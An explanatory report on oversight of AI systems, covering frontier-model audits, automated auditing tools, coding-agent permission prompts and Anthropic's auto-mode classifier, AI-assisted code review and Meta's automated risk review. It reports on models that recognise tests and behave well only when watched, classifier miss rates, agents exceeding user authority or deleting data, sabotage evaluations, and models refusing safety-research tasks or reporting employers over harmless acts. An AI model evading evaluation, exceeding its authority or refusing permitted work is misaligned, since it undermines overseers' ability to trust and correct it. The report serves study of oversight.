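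Each audit would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. A change to any of them would suspend the certificate until someone reviewed the system again. The FDA's change control plans are similar, except that the company and the regulator agree on the permitted changes beforehand. There is no agreement yet on how large a change to a frontier model should trigger a new audit. Auditors would never finish if every small update required one, but if only a new model did, the company could weaken its filters and keep the certificate.

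Outsiders can do a little of this monitoring without the company's help. They can send a model the same questions every day and compare the pattern of answers, which may reveal that the company has replaced or altered the model. Researchers know much less about whether this method can reliably detect changes to the model's filters or to the standing instructions the company gives it.

### Too few auditors

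The organisations that specialise in testing frontier models probably employ only a few hundred people in total, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, has about 15 to 20. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart has substantially less.

The shortage is more serious at higher levels of audit. If an AAL-2 audit occupied ten people for six months, 300 auditors could complete 60 a year, which would be plenty for the small number of frontier companies. If an AAL-3 audit needed 30 people at each company all year, the same 300 could cover only ten companies. These estimates are optimistic, because many of these people also do research and an expert on pathogens can't replace an expert on computer security. But they are consistent with the paper's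 judgement that broad coverage is likely within reach at the lower levels and impossible for now at the highest.

Governments could do the audits themselves, but they struggle to match the industry's salaries. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. Large accounting firms could work with specialists, and universities could supply researchers who already have many of the skills. A new body would accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel those who do it badly. Companies could still pay their own auditors at the lower assurance levels, which creates the same conflict of interest as in security certification, but AAL-3 would require the funding to come from someone else.

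All this would take years to build, and rushing it could do harm. If a law required AAL-2 audits of every frontier company next spring, the companies would find someone to sign them, qualified or not. Under New York's hiring law, one auditor "passed" tools despite lacking most applicants' details.

### An audit team inside the company

Companies could start auditing sooner with their own staff. Banks and listed companies have long had internal auditors, who check how the organisation manages its risks and report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose the same for AI developers. They favour having a permanent chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. Insiders could then handle the most sensitive material, and the specialists would add skills and some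 independence.

They also compare how long different findings stay valid:

| What the auditors examine | Example of a question | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Do the filters block dangerous answers? | Quickly, because people keep finding new jailbreaks |
| The systems around it | Do the logs record who used an unreleased model? | More slowly |
| Governance | Can the safety committee stop a release? | Slowest, because lines of authority seldom change |

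Findings about governance last longest and are the cheapest to obtain, but they reveal the least about what a model can do. An auditor might confirm that the safety committee has the power to stop a release, and the finding could hold for three years. In that time the committee might approve three dangerous models because nobody had tested them properly. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit that tested only models would be out of date for most of the year. They suggest combining all three kinds of audit at different intervals.

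Internal auditors see more than most outsiders, but the company employs them. Brundage and colleagues consider them too dependent to give the public credible assurance on their own. They could usefully watch for changes between outside audits, and the outside auditors could check a sample of their work.

### Can the staff explain what AI built?

Both proposals assume that somebody at the company understands its systems well enough to answer an auditor's questions, which is becoming less certain. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that they completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised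 and approved the result, which a person can do without understanding it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people at an AI company understand its work. Independent auditors embedded in the company would follow its work and choose a piece to study, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. They would then question the people responsible, who would have to answer without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Every important aspect would need someone who understands it, but no single person would need to know everything.

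The auditors would expect a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how the team carried out the work, but only good familiarity with the main findings. The field as a whole understands little about why models behave as they do, and the auditors wouldn't expect anyone to explain the resulting model's behavior beyond that.

If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work, and the company couldn't release anything that depended on it until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release. Teams could appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the audits for those certificates don't test whether staff understand what they build.

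Auditors could give everyone a reason to prepare by examining only a small share of the work. If they picked 5% of contributions at random, a team that made 40 a year would have an 87% chance of facing at least one audit (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The prospect of an audit might itself change behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

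A team could understand its work well enough to pass the audit and still miss a flaw that an AI system introduced, or be unable to predict what the new model will do. The auditors would also have to know enough about frontier research to tell when a team is bluffing, and most people who do already work for the companies. Even so, the audit could show that nobody understands how a model was developed, which a test of the finished model wouldn't reveal. Without that understanding, the company won't know where to look when the model fails.

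### Models that test other models

Software could ease the shortage of auditors, particularly for the slow work of talking to a model and looking for bad behaviour. Anthropic's Petri, an open-source tool released in October 2025, does this in four steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation to explore, for example one in which the model could hide a mistake from its employer.
2. A second model, the "auditor", plays the user, invents documents and tools, and adapts its approach as the conversation develops.
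3. An LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria, scores each transcript for faults such as deception.
4. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

In its first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions against 14 models. The trial revealed a behaviour that few people would have thought to put on a checklist: some models tried to report their fictional employer even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea.

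The saving in labour can be large. Suppose Petri produces 10,000 transcripts, ten of which show a serious fault, and a person needs 15 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 2,500 hours. If the judge catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, people would have about 208 transcripts to read, which would take 52 hours. But they would miss the other two faults, and reading a few hundred unflagged transcripts probably wouldn't find them. Planting known faults would test the judge better.

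A more basic difficulty is that some models recognise when they are being tested. A model might misbehave in 1 of 100 real sessions, but recognise nine out of ten tests and behave well in those. It would then misbehave in only 1 of 1,000 test sessions, so by the 3/*p* rule from the first section, auditors would need 3,000 sessions instead of 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If the model recognised every test, no number of sessions would be enough, however much computing power auditors had. Auditors therefore need tests that look like real use, or ways to examine what happens inside the model.

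Companies acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The same caution applies to encouraging results from outsiders. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in some of the work. Refusals are easy to notice, but competent sabotage would look like an honest mistake in the code.

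### Can AI judge safety research?

An auditor also has to decide whether a company is working on the right problems in a sensible way. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether models can make this kind of judgement. They had a Claude model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For each research question, four people scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. They kept only comparisons between two proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores were at least two points apart.

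That left 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of them, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so in 77%. Almost all the models scored within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, although both are among the best on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, luck can change the scores a lot. Random guessing would get 46 right on average, and between 37 and 55 about 95% of the time. Fable 5 got about 55, so its lead over guessing is uncertain, and the test can't reliably rank the models against one another. The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is harder to explain by luck.

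The experts' labels are also less reliable than the 77% suggests. Before the discussions, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they talked and set aside the judgements they felt unsure of, and to 77% once the test excluded close calls, which should leave the easy pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

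*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger test, also found that models lag behind people. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what research communities later published. The models were better at finding a promising direction than at turning it into a concrete approach.

Neither test measures how well a model audits. Deciding which research is worth doing is much more open-ended than deciding whether a chatbot lied in a transcript, where the judge is given written criteria and the evidence. A model could fail TASTE and still be a useful judge in a tool like Petri. But the results are a reason not to let a model decide alone whether a company's case for releasing a system is convincing, because that also requires weighing risks that nobody can yet measure. AAL-2 auditors would have to make such decisions, so automated tools could save them many hours of reading but would not remove the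 need for scarce experts.

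## Coding agents: people approving actions and reviewing code

Qualified auditors are scarce, but the programmer who uses an AI coding agent also reviews its work. A coding agent writes software by reading and editing files and running commands, often on the programmer's own computer. Programmers check its work so many times a day that researchers have been able to measure how well they do it.

### Two checks on the same work

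Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up an online shop's checkout page. The agent reads the code, edits files, runs tests and perhaps tries to delete old data that seems to be in the way. In Manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. The programmer reads the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

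When the agent has finished, the programmer submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the team's shared code. A colleague reads the change, asks for corrections if necessary, and approves it. Someone then merges it into the shared code.

If a coding agent deletes the customer database, the data is gone before any colleague opens the pull request, so the programmer can prevent the loss only by rejecting the command at the approval prompt. But the programmer could approve fifty sensible commands and still end up with a checkout page that charges some customers twice. Somebody has to read or test the finished code to find that fault.

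In theory, approval prompts are close to ideal. A person sees every risky action and can stop it, a power that the EU's AI Act requires for overseers of high-risk systems. The person decides moments before the action runs, so the decision has little time to go out of date. But the prompts prevent harm only if the person notices when an action is dangerous.

### People approve almost every prompt

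Claude Code's users approve 97% of its action prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks.

The gap between the 97% and the 39% suggests that people think about plans but click through prompts. The 97% alone doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Programmers may also reject a safe plan simply to get a different design, so the 39% doesn't prove that they are good at spotting danger in plans.

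Many programmers say they don't read permission prompts carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission prompts, about 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. This loss of attention after many prompts is known as approval fatigue. One interviewee complained that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

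By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. In those sessions, people approve almost no actions before they run.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user had little information to judge it by. The paper covers only cases that people chose to report, so it can't show how often such accidents happen.

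### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is auto mode, in which a classifier, instead of the user, reviews actions. In August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and published a study to support the decision.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89.0%).

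Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people rejected six that the classifier had allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both checks would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), raising the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught six, probably because the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

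The people therefore stopped about one additional command for every 175 dangerous ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and each prompt took ten seconds to read, preventing one more dangerous action would require reading about 175,000 prompts, which would take nearly 490 hours.

Detection also got worse during long sessions. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but the two figures compare different people because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, and some may have been careless from the start.

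### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic built the classifier, paid for the study and sells an agent that is more useful if it can work for hours without stopping to ask. The testers were also not working on their own code. Someone who loses nothing if an agent wipes a practice project might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of real work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

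Even if programmers working on their own code rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

Missing details are a bigger problem for the 89% figure. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the testers saw. If there were only ten, the classifier made little more than ten separate judgements, however many testers took part. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the classifier would have raised in the same sessions.

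Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

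Real work is a better test than a practice environment, but nobody assigned these users to either mode at random. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing actions themselves on high-stakes systems, where a mistake could do the most damage. Programmers who followed that advice would have made the manual-approval sessions look worse, even if both checks were equally good.

The flagging could also produce a gap by itself. In an invented example, serious harm occurs in five of 1,000 manual sessions and five of 1,000 auto-mode sessions. If the safety systems flag 80 manual sessions and 200 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% for manual and 2.5% for auto mode. That is almost exactly the gap Anthropic found, although the two modes in the example are equally safe.

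The model that graded the sessions will also have made mistakes. If it made them equally often in both modes, they would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one. The mistakes would matter more if the model judged the two kinds of session differently, for example if it counted a click on "approve" as a request.

The real sessions are therefore weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm. The experiment is much stronger evidence that people who click through many prompts miss most dangerous commands, but it doesn't show that the classifier will catch 89% of the dangerous actions agents attempt in ordinary use.

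### What the classifier misses

The classifier did less well in Anthropic's own earlier tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the classifier works. Actions that only read or search files skip it. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the programmer can review and undo them later. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder.

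It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it towards approval. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision.

| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
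|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its employees' work | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the false alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions from about 850 to 40, but it also misses more dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Asking an agent to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, doesn't give it permission to erase the work's history.

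The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The actions were also mistakes that agents had made while trying to be helpful, which are harder to recognise than a command chosen to be clearly dangerous. That may be why the classifier did better in the August study, although Anthropic had also improved it by then. In a separate trial with artificial hostile cases from Apollo Research, those improvements cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

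*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports far more misses in an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The automated checkers of three products approved over half of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

False alarms do less harm here than in most reviews, because the agent usually finds a safer way to continue when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then at the March rates the classifier would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 safe ones in every 10,000. Most of those 40 false alarms would only make the agent try again.

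Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all the prompts. Anthropic conceded in March that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The August study suggests that few people are that careful, at least when they see dozens of prompts.

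### A company that doubled its output

Auto mode makes the second check more important, because edits inside a project can now reach a pull request without any person or classifier having reviewed them. Agents also produce more code for colleagues to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI, and the company reached it in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to each developer's use of AI and can't tell how much of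 the remaining increase was due to AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Part of the difference went to automated reviewers, and part of it to colleagues who approved changes without writing a comment. Applied to 1,000 pull requests before the target and the 3,100 that would have followed at this rate of growth, the percentages that He and colleagues report work out roughly as follows:

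| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| At least one human review | 890 (89%) | 2,110 (68%) |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 390 (39%) | 650 (21%) |
| No human review | 110 (11%) | 990 (32%) |
| Automated review | 190 (19%) | 2,600 (84%) |

People actually commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

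Reviews also took longer. After adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, He and colleagues found that changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final decision. These changes drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of correction. Before the target, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept its overall pace by having more changes bypass this slower review.

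Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, as it probably would have if thinner review had let through a lot of obviously broken code. But the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number of reversals also rose about threefold. Developers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

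Reversals also don't measure undiscovered security holes or how hard the code will be to maintain in three years. The evidence suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse at this company, which paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects. In its older code, where mistakes may be harder to see, AI raised output by only about 12%, which could be due to chance.

### Are AI reviewers better or only faster?

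If automated reviewers find the faults that people used to find, losing some human reviews may not matter. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, looked for changes in review quality across 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: one with no generative AI reviewers, one with language models that only commented, and one with agents that could also explore the code and run tools.

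Reviews became faster in most projects during the agent period. The time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell from 8.5 days to 6.0 in projects that adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 days to 5.9 in those that moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models.

Some of the gain may arise because the researchers measured waiting time per thousand lines of code, and reviews that involved agents tended to cover larger changes. A two-day wait is four days per thousand lines for a 500-line change, but two days per thousand for a 1,000-line change.

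Quality did not improve, though Zhong and colleagues measured it by counting warning signs in the review process, not bugs that reviewers missed. The warning signs included a change of more than 500 lines, a missing description, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's work. From the second period on, 69% to 76% of changes with only human reviewers had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of those with AI reviewers.

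Repeated use of the same reviewer explains most of that difference. It occurred in 16% of changes that only people reviewed and more than half of those that AI reviewed. A project that uses one AI reviewer for every change will trigger this warning automatically, even if the reviews are excellent, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers catch more or fewer bugs than people do. Relying on one model is still a risk, because it may miss the same kind of bug every time.

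It does show how human reviewers behave after an agent has reviewed the code. In most pull requests where an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. After one such summary of a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. The reviewer may have been right, but this kind of review is close to approving a prompt out of habit.

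### Fewer and better questions

A more hopeful interpretation of the figures on plans and prompts is that people review well when they get few requests and each one concerns something they care about. A plan arrives once per task and affects hours of work, so it is more worth reading than the fiftieth request to run a routine command.

The code reviews at the company that doubled its output fit this reading. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after the increase, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of real attention to give.

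If that is right, asking people to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of reviewers who tire, not from tests on real people. Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of them dangerous. If the user has to approve all 200 and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, they stop an average of 0.2 a day. If software selects 20 actions for approval, including three of the dangerous ones, and the less tired user catches 17% of those three, they stop an average of 0.51 a day, even though they never see the fourth.

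Two smaller experiments test parts of this idea. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Some saw an ordinary prompt that described only the next step. Others saw a prompt that repeated the limits the user had set and stated what the action would lead to, such as sending an accountant a file made from private records. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, a model first approved eight harmless actions, leaving people to decide on the other ten.

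| Experiment | Prompts per person | Prompts they should have rejected | Share of those they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Varied, sometimes more than 50 | 1 | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompts that showed consequences | 12 | 6 | 76% |
| Yan, every action | 18 | 7 | 60% |
| Yan, after a model's screening | 10 | 7 | 54% |

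People did far better in the two smaller experiments than in Anthropic's. The tasks were different, but the smaller experiments also had fewer prompts, and a much larger share of them should have been rejected. Someone who has just rejected two requests will probably read the next one with more suspicion.

The results of Hossain and colleagues support giving people meaningful information in prompts. With the fuller prompt, people approved 24% of the unsafe requests instead of 55%. They also rejected slightly more of the safe ones, 14% instead of 8%. Each version had only 20 participants. Most of the improvement came from the additional information, regardless of how it was arranged. A typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, so 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes. Developers are unlikely to tolerate such prompts unless they are rare.

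Yan's results are evidence against the simplest version of the idea, that showing people fewer prompts is enough. The group that saw only ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with eight seconds in the group that saw all 18, and still did no better. But both groups spent only about two minutes in total on their decisions, which gave them little time to get tired, so the experiment can't show what would happen over a working day.

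The subject of the prompt made a much bigger difference. Among people who saw every action, 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Neither action was part of the task, but many people may have been happy for the assistant to make the call. Similarly, 77% of programmers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

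Letting people set rules in advance didn't solve the problem. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. They blocked fewer of those actions than people who reviewed each action individually.

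People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when it goes wrong. Anthropic's measurements, cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who supervises this way may be paying more attention than someone who clicks "approve" every ten seconds, but they can't interrupt in time to stop an irreversible action that takes half a second.

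A company that wants fewer prompts also has to decide how to choose them. If the classifier chooses, people will see only the actions it flags. In Anthropic's experiment, they would have seen none of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, including the six that people stopped. A fixed rule, such as always asking a person before an agent deletes live customer data, doesn't depend on the classifier detecting the danger. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Programmers may be more likely to read those prompts if they see no others.

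## Meta's move from human reviewers to AI in product risk review

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews new features before launch for risks that code review can miss, such as exposing private data or putting children in touch with strangers. Until 2025, its staff did nearly all of this work. Meta has since moved many routine cases to software, but has published very little about whether the software finds problems any better than staff did.

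### What staff reviewed and why they had to

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes the older process. Reviewers asked whether a feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. A product team couldn't release an update until the risk assessors approved it.

Meta is legally required to review its products for privacy risks. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects US consumers, accused Meta, then called Facebook, of breaking a 2012 settlement over users' data. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires a privacy review before the company introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. The company must record the risks, the safeguards and the decision.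 Riskier changes, including anything aimed at minors, need a longer statement that also explains why the company left out other safeguards it knew of.

Each quarter Meta gives an outside assessor a list of its privacy decisions. The assessor evaluates the whole privacy programme every two years until 2040, and must not rely mainly on what managers say.

The order doesn't require a person to do the review. It mentions "manual reviews" in its rules on monitoring outside app developers, but not in those on new products, and it requires the company to consider more efficient technology. Automating the reviews therefore probably doesn't violate the order by itself. The order covers only users' data, but Meta's staff also reviewed features for misinformation and other harms.

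Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) describes a new privacy review team and thousands of people working on privacy-related projects, but the first outside assessment found that the programme needed "substantial additional work". In May 2023 the FTC proposed to bar Meta from launching anything new until the assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps. The public version of the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* omits the detailed findings on product reviews, so outsiders don't know how often the human reviewers missed a risk.

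### A questionnaire and an instant decision

Internal documents that NPR obtained in May 2025 describe the new process. A product team answers a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. Staff still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks or need more feedback in the team's view, but the team decides whether to request a human review.

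Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. It was considering automating even those that cover AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

Suppose a team wants Instagram to suggest new contacts who live nearby. The questionnaire asks whether the feature uses location data and whether minors can use it. If the team answers yes to both, the system might require the team to switch the feature off for under-18s. But a team that designed the feature for adults may answer no to the second question without checking whether teenagers can also use it, and the system would then not impose the requirement.

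### What did Meta automate?

Meta disputes that AI now judges what is safe. In a statement quoted in *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI to review privacy* (Burleigh, 2025), the company said that technology adds "consistency and predictability to low-risk decisions", while people assess novel or complex issues. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said in a conversation reported by IAPP that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write rules in advance and a system applies them.

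In March 2026 Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, described a broader programme "with AI at its core" in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

| | Internal documents, May 2025 | Sherman's reply | Company post, March 2026 |
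|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | An AI-driven system responds to a questionnaire | A system applies rules that people wrote | AI does a first pass in most cases |
| Work left to people | New risks, or projects whose teams ask for a review | Issues that the system flags or that no rule covers | Double-checking for accuracy, and the most novel and high-impact cases |
| Sensitive subjects | Under consideration | Youth protection, AI governance and safety are among the first areas | Privacy, safety and security |

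These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a sensitive subject can involve low-risk decisions, such as changing the colour of a button in teenagers' accounts. If most of Meta's reviews concern changes that small, automating 90% of them isn't necessarily reckless.

Sherman's sentence is harder to accept as a full description, because even when people write every rule, something has to determine which rules apply to a project. If the system classifies a feature as not meant for children, it won't apply the rules on children, however well people wrote them. That classification is a decision about risk, and under the new process it depends on a product team's answers and the software that interprets them.

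It is also unclear what "double-checking" involves. Suppose Meta does 30,000 reviews a year and a full manual review takes five hours. Reviewing everything by hand would take 150,000 hours a year, or about 75 full-time people. Fully reviewing only a tenth of the projects and spending ten minutes checking each of the others would take 19,500 hours, or about ten people. Ten minutes may be enough to confirm that the software applied the right rule, but probably not to discover that the team's description left something out.

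Meta cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management in October 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* quotes a memo in which Protti credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

### The case for automating

Protti writes that, under the old process, experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard intake forms before a review could start. Software can fill in most of such a form and compare a proposal with hundreds of changing data protection laws. It also applies a rule the same way each time, whereas two reviewers might impose different conditions on similar features.

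Software is well suited to checking one rule in the FTC's order. When users delete information, Meta generally has 120 days to erase it from its servers or remove what links it to them. A program could check every new feature for a deletion schedule and flag any that exceeds the limit, a check that a person who has read 40 proposals that week could easily forget.

Some former employees accept part of this argument. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company can't have both speed and quality without more AI, "because humans can only do so much in a period of time". But she also wanted people to check the systems. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, saw room to streamline reviews but warned that quality would suffer if Meta pushed automation too far.

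### Objections from former staff and campaigners

Krieger's main concern was that product managers and engineers supply the answers. Most of them aren't privacy experts, and Meta evaluates them partly on how quickly they launch products. A team that discloses a risk may delay its own launch. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

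A team can also describe its product wrongly without hiding anything. Meta told parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. The FTC alleges that, in 2018 and 2019, coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved. A team that didn't know about the errors would have described the app as safe in any questionnaire, and human reviewers who relied on that description would have missed the errors too. Protti says Meta's AI now looks for gaps in the code during development. That might catch such errors more reliably than a questionnaire or a human reviewer relying on one.

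The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objects to using AI for this work at all. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that a model trained on past assessments will repeat past approvals, including bad ones. They also argue that AI can't identify new kinds of harm because it only reproduces patterns. Judging a product's risks, they say, requires understanding who will use it and how.

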